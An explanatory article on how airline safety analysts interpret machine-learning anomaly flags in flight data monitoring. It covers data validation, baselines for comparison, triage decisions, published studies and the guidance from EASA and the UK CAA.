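# Explaining Machine-Learning Flags in Flight Data to Safety Analysts and Flight Operations Experts

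## What happens after an algorithm flags a flight?

Flight data monitoring (FDM) is the routine analysis of recorded data from ordinary flights to find safety problems before they lead to an accident. In the United States it is called flight operational quality assurance (FOQA). International standards require FDM of airlines that fly aeroplanes heavier than 27,000 kilograms, or some smaller aeroplanes that enter service from 2027, according to the Hong Kong Civil Aviation Department's *Flight Data Monitoring* (2025). In the United States it is voluntary under the Federal Aviation Administration's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004), a circular that is still active. Regulators intend the programmes to be non-punitive. Airlines are supposed to use the data to correct procedures, training and equipment, and to discipline pilots only in rare cases such as gross negligence.

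Most FDM checks each flight against limits set by experts. Machine-learning tools also flag flights that look unlike the rest. A safety analyst then has to decide what each flag means, and the software gives no reason for it unless someone has built in an explanation.

### What the aircraft records, and what a limit catches

The data come from a quick access recorder (QAR), an onboard device separate from the crash-protected "black box". Airlines can easily download data from the QAR, which often holds more than the black box. The FAA describes QARs that store over 2,000 parameters, and a typical parameter, such as airspeed, pitch or flap position, is recorded once a second. In *Data-Driven Safety*, Oza and Stephens (2021) put the output of a modern airliner at nearly a gigabyte per flight. Nobody can read that much data, so software screens it first.

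The traditional first pass looks for exceedances, which are events in which a parameter crosses a limit that experts set in advance. In the FAA's example, an airline might count every bank angle beyond 45 degrees for its trend statistics and look more closely at any that reaches 60, perhaps by asking the crew. Most rules combine several conditions, according to *Flight Data Analysis Programmes (FDAP) for air transport operations* (2025), guidance from the Australian regulator, CASA. Rules can also grade severity. Where an airline's procedures require the aircraft to be ready for landing by 1,000 feet, the Hong Kong guide suggests triggers at 1,000, 800 and 600 feet to distinguish slightly late crews from very late ones.

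An exceedance comes with an explanation, because the rule that triggered it specifies the parameter and the limit. The hazard is usually obvious too, since a person wrote the rule with some danger in mind.

However, a rule catches only what its author thought of. Roughly 4% of flights contain an exceedance, according to a figure cited in *Applying artificial neural networks for multidimensional anomaly detection* (Nichanian, Koch and Li, 2025), and airlines leave most of the remaining data unexamined. Nichanian, Koch and Li studied 1,332 approaches to Tenerife South, where the headwind can rise sharply in the last three miles before the runway. They grouped the approaches by the shape of the headwind change and picked out three groups, totaling 88 flights, with a sudden rise of about 15 knots or more. The airline's exceedance-based analysis had found 27 flights with wind changes. In many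 of the others, the crew presumably coped well enough that no parameter crossed a limit.

The comparison makes the algorithm look somewhat better than it is. The researchers already knew about the Tenerife wind and chose the airport and the variable with it in mind. The groups also overlapped heavily, with a separation score of about zero on a scale from −1 to 1, so 88 is a rough count. Nobody established how many of those 88 flights were worth learning from. Still, the blind spot is real, and anomaly detectors are meant to cover it.

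### What an anomaly score measures

An anomaly detector learns what is normal from a large set of flights. It then gives each new flight, or each phase of it (such as takeoff, climb, approach or landing), an anomaly score that measures how far it departs from the flights the detector treats as normal. Analysts usually want phases treated separately, because a speed that is routine early in the descent would be alarming over the runway. The detector flags a flight or phase for human review if its score is high enough.

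A toy version shows the arithmetic. Suppose that comparable flights (the baseline flights) pass 1,000 feet on approach at 140 knots on average, with a standard deviation of 5 knots, and descend at 700 feet per minute, with a standard deviation of 100. A new flight passes at 150 knots, descending at 900 feet per minute. It is two standard deviations from average on each parameter, and one simple score is the combined distance:

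√(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8

The descent rate is under the FAA's sample limit of 1,000 feet per minute, and 150 knots may well be within limits too, so an exceedance program might not flag this flight. The detector flags it because both readings are high at once. But a flight at 130 knots and 500 feet per minute, which is too slow and too shallow, also scores 2.8. The score measures how far a flight is from normal. It doesn't identify a hazard or, in this case, show whether the readings were too high or too low.

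Detectors used in practice handle dozens of parameters over hundreds of seconds, and what they flag depends a good deal on their design. *Semi-Markov Switching Vector Autoregressive Model-based Anomaly Detection in Aviation Systems* (2016) ranked 20,000 airline flights by how anomalous they were below 10,000 feet. The main model's top 100 included 19 go-arounds (landings the crew broke off to climb away), 11 flights with unusual switch changes and 2 that strayed from the glide slope. A simpler model placed only 3 go-arounds in its top 100 from the same flights. The full set contained 61 go-arounds, so the main model left 42 outside its top 100.

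A statistically rare flight may be safe. A go-around, for example, is rare, but it is what pilots should do when an approach goes badly. *Autoencoding Features for Aviation Machine Learning Problems* (2020) classed 9.5% of radar tracks of arrivals at Las Vegas as anomalous, and 42% of those involved helicopters, which fly differently from airliners.

After an algorithm flags a flight as unusual, a person must judge whether it is operationally significant, meaning that it matters for safety or operations. Oza and Stephens, who work on these detectors at NASA, call excessive false alarms a well-known problem. An airline can reduce false alarms by raising the cutoff for flagging a flight, but it will then miss more of the flights that matter.

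### One flag, from the gate to a decision

The Hong Kong guide mentions a go-around in which more than 30 seconds passed between selecting the flaps and raising the landing gear. The airline found it during a routine analysis of go-arounds, without machine learning. A detector might well flag such a flight, so suppose that one had flagged this one.

The aircraft parks in the evening, and if it has a wireless recorder, the data transfer to the airline's server starts once the engines are off. Older recorders need someone to collect a memory card or disk. The FAA's circular gives intervals of 3 to 20 days for this, and by then the crew may remember little. Overnight, software converts the raw binary into feet, knots and degrees, tests the recording for faults, runs the exceedance rules and computes the anomaly scores. In the morning, the go-around appears on the FDM analyst's list.

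The analyst first checks whether the data are accurate. According to the Hong Kong guide, accelerometers sometimes stick and show 1.3 g on a stationary aircraft. A faulty gear sensor could also indicate a 30-second delay that never happened. To catch such errors, the analyst compares related parameters. At takeoff, for instance, a rise in pitch should come with an elevator movement and an increase in vertical acceleration. Accurate data can also be misleading. In the FAA's example, an aircraft appears to drift far off its approach beam, but the crew is making a sidestep, an approach to one runway that ends with a landing on a parallel one.

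If the flag is not dismissed, someone who knows the operation has to review it. CASA describes a flight operations interpreter, usually an experienced pilot on the type who knows the airline's routes and procedures, and a technical interpreter, who covers engines and structures. They consider the flight alongside the weather, the airfield and any report the crew filed. In American programmes, a FOQA monitoring team drawn from the airline and its pilots reviews events for validity and significance and recommends what to do. At a small airline, one person may fill several of these roles. Other airlines contract the analysis out, and *Training requirements for FDM analysts* (Cuesta, Olivera and colleagues, 2024) points out that a contractor may never see the crew reports or the airline's own procedures.

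Their report, written for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), also found that European rules set no training requirements for FDM analysts, although the job now involves complex events and far more data than it used to. EASA has since updated its guidance in *ED Decision 2025/020/R* (2025) to make FDM programmes more effective.

None of these people can contact the pilots directly. Airlines remove crew identities from the data early on, and only a gatekeeper can restore them, for a limited time. In the United States the gatekeeper is typically a line captain chosen by the pilots' association, and nobody may follow up with an individual pilot unless the gatekeeper agrees. CASA calls the role the flight crew contact person, who "should be the only person permitted" to connect identifying data with an event. The UK CAA's *AMC1 ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring* allows the contact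 to go through a third party acceptable to both staff and management. These restrictions protect the trust on which the programme depends, but they also mean that an analyst often has to assess a flight without hearing from its crew.

The analyst triages each flag, deciding whether to dismiss it, watch for repeats, investigate further or act. Acting usually means persuading someone else to act. Under the UK text, the safety manager identifies and assesses an issue, then passes it to the manager of the process concerned, who takes the safety action. Flight operations can rewrite a procedure, the training department can change a simulator session, and maintenance can inspect an aircraft. In the go-around case, the airline added go-arounds to its next round of simulator checks.

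Some flags require action before the full chain is complete. A very heavy landing that nobody reported may have damaged the aircraft, so under the Hong Kong guide the structural check comes before any talk with the crew, and someone should ideally take a basic look at the data before the next flight. In the guide's sample record of such a case, maintenance inspected the structure and found no damage, and operations interviewed the crew and revised the briefing for that airfield. The analyst then kept monitoring landings there for a recurrence.

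### Three things an explanation can describe

An explanation here is whatever accompanies a flag to show why the flight is on the list. It might be a ranking of parameters, a shaded stretch on a plot or a sentence of text. Many explanations are based on an attribution, which divides the model's output among the parameters or moments that produced it. The division is easy in the toy example, where speed and descent rate each contribute 4 to the squared score of 8. A neural network's output is harder to divide, and dividing it involves choices that the toy example did not.

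The question "Why did this flight get flagged?" can be about the model, the flight or the cause, and a good answer about one may be a poor answer about the others.

An explanation of the model describes what the software computed. For the go-around, the explanation might be that the landing-gear signal contributed most of the score. Someone who knows nothing about aviation can test this by changing the gear signal and seeing whether the score falls.

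An explanation of the flight describes what was unusual about it, such as the gear staying down for more than 30 seconds after the flap selection, when crews normally raise it much sooner. Analysts can check this by comparing the flight with other go-arounds. The explanation can be false even when the explanation of the model is true. If an accelerometer sticks at 1.3 g, for example, vertical acceleration drives the score even though the aircraft did nothing unusual. Conversely, an analyst may correctly notice the late gear retraction on a flight that the model flagged for its engine settings, and wrongly conclude that the model detects late retraction.

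Explaining the cause of a flagged event means saying why it happened, and the recording seldom settles that. In EOFDM's *Flight data monitoring analysis techniques and principles* (2021), working pilots and analysts from European airlines say that nobody should draw conclusions from flight data alone, because weather, traffic, workload and distraction all affect what a crew does. The airline with the late gear retraction learned about a possible cause only in the simulator, where it saw how easily a crew can forget to raise the gear if the pilot who is not flying fails to call "positive climb". This showed how such a delay can happen, but did not establish why it happened on that particular flight.

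Nichanian and colleagues report that EASA regards the difficulty of understanding an AI algorithm, and therefore of explaining its behaviour, as the main challenge for AI in aviation. They recommend their own method partly because it is simpler. But simplicity helps with only part of the problem. The two-parameter score above is as transparent as a model can be, yet the analyst still can't tell from it why the aircraft was fast.

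In one of the three groups of Tenerife flights, airspeed rose above its target at around 500 feet and the engines dropped to idle because the headwind increased at that height. An accurate description of the airspeed and engines alone would suggest that the crews had arrived too fast. An analyst who mistook that description for the cause could recommend retraining pilots who had handled the wind correctly.

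## What must an analyst know before acting on a flag?

To avoid retraining pilots who handled the wind correctly, an analyst has to find out several things that an anomaly score doesn't contain. Regulators have published advice on how to do this for exceedances. The UK CAA's *GM3 ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring* refers airlines to the *Manual on Flight Data Analysis Programmes (FDAP)* (2021) from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, and to the UK CAA's own guide, CAP 739. CAP 739 dates from 2013, but the UK CAA still lists it as current, and the Hong Kong guide shares many of its examples.

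Adapted to flags from an anomaly detector, the procedure in CAP 739 comes down to seven questions, in roughly this order:

1. Are the data sound?
2. Which parameters were unusual, by how much, and when?
3. Unusual compared with which flights?
4. Do weather, weight, the runway, air traffic control or a known procedure explain it?
5. Has it happened before?
6. How close was it to harm?
7. Who could act on it?

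With an exceedance rule, the analyst knows the answer to the second question in advance, but with an anomaly flag, the analyst may have to work it out. That answer depends on which flights were chosen as the baseline, since an approach that is unusual for one runway may be routine for another.

### Whether the reading is real, and what was odd about it

The UK CAA wants analysts to check the data twice, once before interpreting the flight and again during the operational assessment, because the first check can miss subtle errors. Some errors come from the recording system. For example, one pitch reading in each second may break the trend because the system has picked up a value left over from the previous second. Other errors come from the analysis software. If it takes the aircraft's weight from the wrong source, it can calculate the wrong target speed and make a well-flown approach look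 too fast or too slow.

Physics provides some checks. In a level, coordinated turn at bank angle φ, the vertical acceleration that the aircraft records should be

n = 1 / cos φ

in units of g. That gives about 1.15 g at 30 degrees of bank and 1.4 g at 45 degrees. If the recording shows a steady 45-degree turn at constant height while the accelerometer stays at 1.0 g, at least one of the signals is wrong.

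A fault can also hide an event. CAP 739 describes acceleration data passing through a unit that filters out rapid changes, so that a hard landing leaves no peak. An analyst cannot judge from a smooth trace how hard such an aircraft landed.

Analysts have more reason to trust some parameters than others. Airspeed and altitude change on every flight, so people notice errors in them. Ground-proximity warnings and alternate flap settings appear rarely, and maintenance staff can test some signals only in the workshop. A signal that almost never changes can look extremely anomalous to a detector when it does, yet the airline has had the fewest chances to verify it.

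Once the data pass, the analyst needs to know what was unusual in terms that a pilot would use. "Ten knots fast at 1,000 feet" is much easier to act on than "two standard deviations from average", because a pilot can compare it with the airline's standard operating procedures. CAP 739 suggests marking on the trace of a typical flight the points where those procedures call for an action. In its example, the crew retracts the gear once the aircraft is climbing, and selects flaps up and climb thrust at 1,000 feet. An analyst with such a trace can see whether a change came early, late or not at all, which is more useful than knowing it came 212 seconds into the recording.

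### Whether something ordinary explains it

The evidence for an innocent explanation is often not in the recording. For takeoffs and approaches, the UK CAA tells analysts to consider local terrain, airfield altitude, noise-abatement procedures, available approach aids, how local controllers handle traffic, and bad weather. EOFDM adds visibility and congested radio frequencies. Its members suggest combining flight data with weather records and with the position signals that aircraft broadcast (ADS-B), which can show where other traffic was.

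The crew may already have explained the flagged flight in a safety report. Analysts should look for one early, because otherwise two people may investigate the same incident, each with only part of the evidence. Conversely, if a pilot reports an incident that the software did not detect, the data or the detection logic may have failed.

If there is no report, the analyst has to decide quickly whether to ask for a confidential talk with the crew. The crew can describe a late instruction from a controller, a technical problem or another aircraft in the way. CAP 739 lists hurried approaches at busy airports and unreported hard landings among the cases where such a talk helps most.

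A routine explanation for a flag doesn't settle whether the flight was safe. Suppose flights on a published departure route at one airfield keep triggering an event. That pattern is a reason to stop asking about any one crew. The UK CAA recommends adding a condition for that airfield, so that the event still works everywhere else and the airline can still monitor the route. It also points out that the procedure itself may need another look.

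### Whether it has happened before, and how close it came to harm

A single odd flight may be a fluke or part of a pattern that is easy to miss. After a Boeing 767 landed hard at Bristol, UK accident investigators found from past data that the operator's hard-landing rate was unusually high on Runway 09 compared with the airport's other runway. The operator had been counting hard landings by airport, and the count for Bristol looked normal.

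It is easy to see how this can happen. Suppose that one runway takes 75% of the landings and has 2 hard landings per 1,000, while the other takes 25% and has 10 per 1,000. The airport's overall rate is then

0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 10 = 4 per 1,000

which may not stand out, although one runway is five times worse than the other. The Bristol operator also had no threshold for the rate of hard landings above which it would act. The UK CAA now recommends that operators analyze landings by runway and set such limits in advance.

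Repeats are harder to count for anomaly flags than for defined events such as hard landings, because two flights with the same anomaly score may have nothing in common. To find out whether an oddity has occurred before, the analyst has to describe it precisely enough to search for it. In practice this often means writing a new exceedance rule, so a good explanation of one flag can improve the traditional exceedance system.

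To judge how close a flight came to harm, an analyst must consider both how it ended and whether the same actions could end worse in other conditions. CAP 739 gives the example of a long landing after a hurried approach, where the aircraft stopped in time only because that runway had good braking. In another example, a crew responded slowly to a warning that they were below the glide slope, but avoided harm because the aircraft was on the centerline and no critical terrain lay below.

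The usual tool for this is a matrix that combines severity with likelihood. In the UK CAA's version, both are rated from 1 to 5. Severity runs from little consequence to an destroyed aircraft and multiple deaths, and the top likelihood rating means more than once per 1,000 hours. The matrix works reasonably well for hard landings because airlines can count them. For a novel anomaly, the airline may have seen only one case, so any estimate of likelihood is close to a guess.

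An industry group called Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) takes another approach and asks what remained to prevent the event from becoming the most credible accident. In the long-landing example, it was a dry runway or something like it, which the crew did not provide. This question suits a single odd flight better because an experienced reviewer can attempt it without a rate, but the reviewer has to know in some detail what happened.

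Some hazards are indirect. A false ground-proximity warning does little harm by itself, but pilots who hear many of them may react too slowly to a real one. An analyst who rates each flight separately could dismiss every one of these warnings and miss their combined effect.

### What review pilots made of an algorithm's outliers

Oehling and Barry, in *Using machine learning methods in airline flight data monitoring* (2019), put an anomaly detector's flags through an airline's normal review. They analyzed 1,097,943 approaches from about three years of flying by roughly 300 aircraft. At each of the last ten miles before the runway, they took six measurements:

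- distance from the runway centerline
- height
- airspeed
- the angle between the aircraft's track and the runway
- the angle of descent
- acceleration along the flight path

Each approach thus became a list of 60 numbers. The method, Local Outlier Probability, compares how close a flight is to its nearest neighbors with how close those neighbors are to their own. A flight in a much emptier region than its neighbors scores near 1, and a flight in the middle of a dense cluster scores near 0.

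The researchers took all 134 flights that scored at least 0.99, about one flight in 8,000. The airline's review pilots then rated them with the same ARMS-based method they used for exceedances. The ten reviewers divided their time between flying and flight data work, and averaged more than 15 years' experience as pilots and more than 10 in FDM.

The reviewers rated 22 of the 134 flights as relevant to safety. The other 112 were false alarms, including 27 that came from a single recording fault. Reviewers already knew about 5 of the 22 from the airline's exceedance system, so the algorithm found 17 new cases.

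About 16% of the algorithm's flags were relevant, compared with 23% of the exceedances the airline reviewed. Without the recording fault, its figure would have been 21%, which is respectable against rules the airline had been tuning for 15 years. Nobody knows how many relevant flights both systems missed, because finding out would mean reviewing tens or hundreds of thousands of uneventful flights.

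The airline's software had already detected problems in two of the 17 "new" cases. Both were unstable approaches by Airbus A320s, and they were among the most serious finds. One flight had triggered two exceedances graded "medium" and the other had triggered five, but the airline reviewed only those graded "high", so nobody looked at either flight. Reviewers gave both flights the second-highest severity the airline had observed for any approach. The algorithm was useful here because it combined the deviations, though the airline could perhaps have found these two flights by adding up its medium exceedances.

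The model also flagged types of events for which the airline had no rule. On three flights, the aircraft flew a full circle on final approach. All three scored at least 0.99, but reviewers rated the lowest circle as relevant to safety and the other two as less severe. The severity depended on how close the aircraft was to the ground, which the reviewers had to judge for themselves.

Oehling and Barry don't report what the reviewers had on their screens, what information they lacked, or how long they spent on each flight. They also don't say whether anyone told the reviewers which of the 60 measurements had made a flight stand out. The score was one number per flight, and its inputs left out flap position, landing gear, aircraft weight and any direct measure of wind. The medium events for the two A320s included late flaps and late gear, so even a perfectly faithful explanation of the algorithm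 could have included speed, height or flight path on those approaches, but not the flaps or gear.

The researchers didn't consider the lack of explanation a problem. They argued that an expert inspects every suspected abnormality in FDM anyway, so the algorithm only has to direct the expert to the right flight. This was reasonable in their study because 134 flags in three years is less than one a week, so a reviewer has time to investigate each one from scratch.

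The argument gets weaker as flags become more common. About 1% of flights scored 0.8 or more. If the airline had set the cutoff there, it would have had about 11,000 flags, or ten a day, on top of the roughly eight exceedances a day its reviewers already handled. At that volume, a pointer that correctly identified the parameter and the mile could save a lot of work.

The percentages also depend on reviewers' ratings, and it is uncertain how consistent those are. The researchers knew of no academic work on how well review pilots agree with one another. Two reviewers gave slightly different ratings to one flight that both systems had flagged. That is only one case, but any later study that scores explanations against expert judgment will face the same uncertainty.

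### The same landing for three people

Different people need different answers about the same flag. Take a hard landing.

After a hard-landing flag, a maintenance engineer wants to know which aircraft was involved, how hard it landed and whether the sensor can be trusted. The engineer doesn't need to know who the pilots were, and EOFDM calls for a written procedure, signed by all parties, to keep crew identities confidential when maintenance staff use the data.

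A fleet or training captain wants to know what the crew did, how it differed from the procedure and whether other crews do the same. The aircraft's identity usually doesn't matter to them. CAP 739 gives the example of how fast pilots raise the nose at takeoff. If the rate varies with weight and location, the cause might be an inaccurate training simulator, a problem at one airfield or a new intake of pilots. The captain can't tell which from one flagged takeoff and needs a comparison across many flights. If a crew comes in to discuss the flight, traces and animations of it can help.

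The safety analyst has to decide whether to involve the engineer or the captain. An explanation for the analyst can therefore be rough, as long as it quickly shows where to look. The engineer needs an exact value, and the captain needs a description of the flying.

The possible actions differ just as much in the evidence they require:

| Action | What the analyst needs first |
|---|---|
| Dismiss the flag | A data fault, or an ordinary explanation that leaves no safety concern, recorded with the flag |
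| Watch for repeats | A description precise enough to search for, and a rate at which the airline will act |
| Investigate further | A specific question, and prompt contact with the crew through the authorized person if only they can answer it |
| Inspect the aircraft | A credible sign of damage and the aircraft's identity |
| Change a procedure or training | Evidence of a hazard, a well-supported cause, and a manager with the authority to make the change |

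An inspection needs the least explanation, because a needless inspection wastes some time, while a missed one could lead to the loss of an aircraft. Changing a procedure needs the most, because a new procedure affects every crew and can move the risk somewhere else. For example, if an airline changes its procedures to reduce high descent rates at one airfield, CAP 739 advises it to check that other measures there do not get worse.

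Analysts should also record the flags they dismiss. The UK CAA recommends keeping erroneous events in the database and marking them invalid, so the airline can use them to refine its software. If the analyst finds a real hazard, the airline must either act or record why it is not acting. The UK CAA expects the responsible manager to act within a time that reflects the issue's severity.

### What EASA's AI guidance asks of an explanation

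In *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, EASA (2026) told Asia-Pacific regulators that users, organizations and authorities need information about a system's purpose, assumptions and limits, and about what its outputs mean. It said the level of explanation should be "fit for the safety and operational context". The paper doesn't prescribe a format or require that an engineer and a training captain receive the same explanation.

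EASA's thinking on AI covers ground-based analysis tools. EASA lists safety data analysis among the uses of AI in aviation, and mentions tools that find patterns in large data sets or prioritize safety information. A detector that leaves the decision to an analyst appears to fit what EASA calls Level 1, where AI helps people gather information, analyze it or make decisions.

However, neither of EASA's latest texts yet requires an airline to explain its flags. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. These would apply first to the aviation domains named in Article 108 of the EU's AI Act and may later extend to others. A second proposal will link the framework to existing aviation rules, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. EASA (2026) also released Proposed Issue 03 of its AI Concept Paper, a new draft of its technical guidance, and took comments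 until August 12. In September, Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported that the agency was moving toward requirements for specific domains.

For an airline choosing a tool now, the most useful part of EASA's paper is probably its test for whether a tool used by an approved organization needs formal qualification. The tool may not need it if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in a safety-related activity without such a check, EASA holds that the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

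By that test, an anomaly detector that only adds flights to the analyst's list seems to need little explanation, because the analyst checks each flag against the recording and the exceedance rules still run on every flight. It would need more if the airline stopped reviewing some exceedances because the detector gave those flights low scores. The airline would then be relying on low scores that nobody checks.

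Explanations can create the same kind of reliance. An analyst who reads "flagged because of a gear sensor fault" and dismisses the flight without opening the trace has verified nothing. EASA warns that people may trust a system's outputs too much or too little, and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. Oehling and Barry argued for doing without explanations on the assumption that an expert would examine the data each time, but a convincing explanation makes it easier for the expert to skip that step.

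## Which flights should a flagged flight be compared with?

A pointer such as "this approach was fast" means little until the analyst knows what it was fast compared with. Suppose an aircraft passes 1,000 feet at 145 knots. The airline's other flights of that type average 137 knots at that height, with a standard deviation of 5, so this one is

(145 − 137) / 5 = 1.6

standard deviations fast. If speeds follow a bell curve, about one flight in 18 is faster, so this one is hardly worth a look.

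But this aircraft was light. Lift grows with the square of speed, so the speed an aircraft needs rises with the square root of its weight. An aircraft about 9% lighter than average should fly about 4% slower, which makes the target here 131 knots. If flights scatter around their own targets with a standard deviation of 4, then the same approach is

(145 − 131) / 4 = 3.5

standard deviations fast, which is a lot.

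The choice of baseline affects both whether a flight is flagged and how the flag is explained. Suppose the aircraft was also descending at 900 feet per minute, where flights average 700 with a standard deviation of 100, whatever their weight. Against the fleet, descent rate contributes 4 to the squared score and speed only 2.6, so the flight looks mainly like a steep descent. Against the weight-based target, descent rate still contributes 4 but speed contributes 12.3, so the flight looks like a light aircraft flown much too fast. Taking the square root of each total gives a combined score of 2.6 against the fleet and 4.0 against the weight-based target. With a cutoff of 3, an airline that compares flights with the whole fleet would not flag this one.

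### Lining up the flights

To compare two flights, software has to match each moment of one with an equivalent moment of the other. It divides the flights into phases, picks an event in each phase that every flight shares, and takes readings at fixed steps from that event.

In *Anomaly Detection in Airline Routine Operations Using Flight Data Recorder Data*, Li (2013) aligned takeoffs and approaches so that they could be compared across flights. For takeoffs, Li sampled every parameter once a second for 90 seconds, starting when the crew applied takeoff power. For approaches, Li worked backward from touchdown over the last six nautical miles. Li also converted altitudes to heights above the airport, so that an approach to a high airfield could be compared with one at sea level. With 69 parameters and 91 readings of each, an approach became a list of 6,279 numbers.

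Li measured approaches by distance because procedures usually tie the crew's actions to distance or height. Jasra, Valentino and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Unsupervised Machine Learning Methods for Anomaly Detection*, instead used time, taking the last three minutes of 674 landings by one aircraft at Detroit. This gave every flight the same number of readings without stretching or compressing the data, and they argued that seconds matter when a crew has to react.

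How an analyst lines up the flights, by time or by distance, affects what looks unusual. Two aircraft might fly the same 3-degree path, one with a groundspeed of 140 knots and the other slowed to 120 by a stronger headwind. Eighty seconds before touchdown, the faster aircraft is 3.1 nautical miles out at roughly 990 feet, and the slower one is 2.7 nautical miles out at roughly 850 feet. An analyst who lines them up by time will see the slower aircraft as 140 feet low, even though both are on the correct path. Lining them up by distance removes the difference. Distance or height is therefore better for judging the flight path, and time is better for judging how quickly a crew responded to something.

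Neither height nor touchdown works well as an anchor for a go-around, because the aircraft passes the same heights twice and doesn't touch down. Li's method covers only phases with a clear event at one end. To compare the go-around in which the crew retracted the gear late with other go-arounds, an airline would need another anchor, such as the moment the crew applied go-around thrust.

### Percentile bands and standard deviations

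Once the flights are aligned, the software can calculate what is normal at each step, for example by using percentiles of the baseline flights' values. Li used a band from the 25th to the 75th percentile, which contains the middle half of the flights, and a wider one from the 5th to the 95th, which contains the middle 90%.

Ordinary flights often leave the wider band. The band is defined so that 10% of baseline flights fall outside it on any given parameter at any given step. With 60 continuously varying parameters, the average flight is therefore outside the band on about six at any moment. An explanation that lists every parameter outside its band will list several even for an ordinary flight.

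A flight can also be unusual while staying within the band. Li shows a landing approach on which engine fan speed followed an abnormal pattern for several miles, although no single reading was far from normal.

Percentiles give a flight's rank, but not how far it is from the rest. Standard deviations measure that distance and put different fleets and parameters on one scale. In an example from EOFDM, one group averages 142 knots with a standard deviation of 6, and another averages 127 knots with a standard deviation of 9. A speed of 151 knots in the first group is 1.5 standard deviations above average, so it is less unusual than 109 knots in the second, which is 2 below.

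A little bad data can badly distort averages and standard deviations. When EOFDM added two wild values to 100 readings that averaged about 10, the average jumped to 30 while the median barely moved. EOFDM also warns that assuming a bell curve can badly underestimate how often extreme values occur. On a bell curve, only about one flight in 4,300 would be more than 3.5 standard deviations faster than average. The real share is probably higher, so an explanation should say how many standard deviations the flight was from average and leave out the odds.

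### Which conditions to match

EOFDM's basic advice is to compare similar flights, for instance by grouping them by aircraft type, route and runway. NASA's *SDAS Analyzing Multivariate FOQA Data during Approach Some Success Stories* likewise compares approaches with normal profiles for the same destination airport.

The runway alone can make a large difference. Höhndorf and Holzapfel sorted Airbus A320 landings by airport and runway in *Identification of Safety Critical Scenarios for Airlines using Machine Learning*, and measured how long crews waited after touchdown before braking manually. The last column below is a calculation from their figures, for a crew that waits 20 seconds.

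| Baseline | Average wait | Standard deviation | A 20-second wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| All landings | 11.6 s | 9.9 s | 0.8 SD late |
| Zurich, Runway 14 | 16.9 s | 9.2 s | 0.3 SD late |
| Frankfurt, Runway 07R | 20.0 s | 14.8 s | Average |
| Bilbao, Runway 30 | 9.9 s | 4.6 s | 2.2 SD late |

At Zurich, the exits are at the far end of the runway, so crews have little reason to brake early. Bilbao's runway is rather short and its winds are notorious. A wait that is sensible at Zurich deserves a question at Bilbao, and the all-landings baseline would miss the difference. (These scores are rough, since a wait can't be negative and the large standard deviations suggest a long tail of late braking.)

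A good rule is to match flights on the conditions the crew was given, such as the runway, weight and wind, and not on what the crew chose. One of Li's flagged flights was a Boeing 777 that landed with flaps at 25, while most used 30. It needed less thrust than usual, but its height, speed and pitch stayed within the 90% band. If the analyst compared it only with other flaps-25 landings, the low thrust would rightly look normal, but the analyst wouldn't learn that the flap setting was unusual.

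Matching can also produce a spurious finding. Höhndorf and Holzapfel's algorithm ranked Frankfurt landings above 60 metric tons among the three most unusual groups in their data, mainly because the researchers had selected those landings for being heavy and then included weight in the comparison.

Leaving out a condition causes the opposite problem. Jasra and colleagues excluded weather from their inputs so that the algorithm would treat all flights alike. One flagged flight strayed from the radio beam that marks the runway centerline, and the crew took almost a minute to correct it. The algorithm's explanation consisted of the beam deviation and the drift angle. Experts then checked the wind, which had swung by 45 degrees in about 30 seconds. They concluded that the crew had been slow to set the gear and flaps afterward but had kept the aircraft under control. An analyst who saw only the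 algorithm's explanation could easily have blamed the crew for the deviation itself.

### The fleet, the cluster and the nearest neighbors

The simplest approach is to compare a flagged flight with the whole fleet. NASA's early Morning Report tool scored flights by their distance from a single center, and Li criticized this because normal flights form several groups.

A clustering algorithm finds such groups without anyone specifying them. Among 365 Boeing 777 takeoffs, Li's method put eight in a cluster of their own. All eight were from Johannesburg, where the thin air at 5,558 feet above sea level reduces takeoff performance. Each of these takeoffs looks sluggish compared with the fleet but ordinary compared with the rest of its cluster.

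Clustering can also reveal unusual combinations of parameter values. In *An Incremental Clustering Method for Anomaly Detection in Flight Data*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2020) found a takeoff that matched one cluster on most parameters but had the flap setting of another. Many flights used that setting, so it would probably fall within a fleet-wide band. It was unusual only for a takeoff that otherwise resembled the first cluster.

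However, clusters depend on the algorithm's settings. Li's data included seven takeoffs at reduced power, which is a routine procedure. When Li set the method to flag the top 1% of takeoffs, those seven belonged to the main cluster. At 3% they formed their own cluster, and at 5% they were all outliers. An airline chooses this percentage largely by how many flags its staff can review, so staffing could determine whether a reduced-power takeoff counts as normal.

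Li also tried clustering individual moments instead of whole approaches. In 10,528 A320 approaches, this method found 35 typical states, such as flying an instrument approach on autopilot or deploying reverse thrust, and measured how often each occurs at each distance from the runway. A moment is unusual if it fits no state, or if it fits one that rarely occurs at that distance from the runway, such as a landing flare six miles away.

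A nearest-neighbor baseline compares the flagged flight with the flights most similar to it, without drawing borders between clusters. Jasra and colleagues used the Local Outlier Factor, which is closely related to the method that Oehling and Barry used but has a different scale. A Local Outlier Factor near 1 is normal, and more isolated flights score higher.

With a cutoff of 1, the method flagged 115 of the 674 Detroit landings, but the experts considered many of them normal. The researchers then applied a common statistical rule for outliers, which raised the cutoff to 1.4 and left 26 flags, 25 of which the experts judged to be real anomalies. The clustering algorithm from Li's study flagged 55 flights, of which 21 were real anomalies. A simpler clustering algorithm flagged 10, all of them real, but missed 15 other real anomalies.

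These results probably overstate how well the nearest-neighbor method works, because the researchers raised its cutoff after seeing how it did on the same landings and based the list of real anomalies on its flags. Experts examined 20 of the 89 flights that the higher cutoff removed, and the researchers assumed the other 69 were normal. Conventional exceedance rules found 22 of the 25 anomalies with no false alarms.

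An airline that explains flags by comparing flights with their neighbors has to decide what "similar" means. The software should pick neighbors by weight, wind and runway, leave out flights already known to be abnormal, and then compare speeds. If it picks neighbors by all parameters, including speed, a fast flight will get fast neighbors and its speed will look normal.

The number of neighbors matters too. With the 33 that Jasra and colleagues used, each of Li's eight Johannesburg takeoffs would have at least 26 neighbors from other airports and would look sluggish again. With only five, all the neighbors could be from Johannesburg.

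No single baseline is right for every purpose, so I think it is practical to show two, one for the fleet and one for the runway. An approach that is unusual for the fleet but ordinary for the runway suggests that analysts should look into the runway. They should look into the flight itself if the approach is ordinary for the fleet but unusual for the runway.

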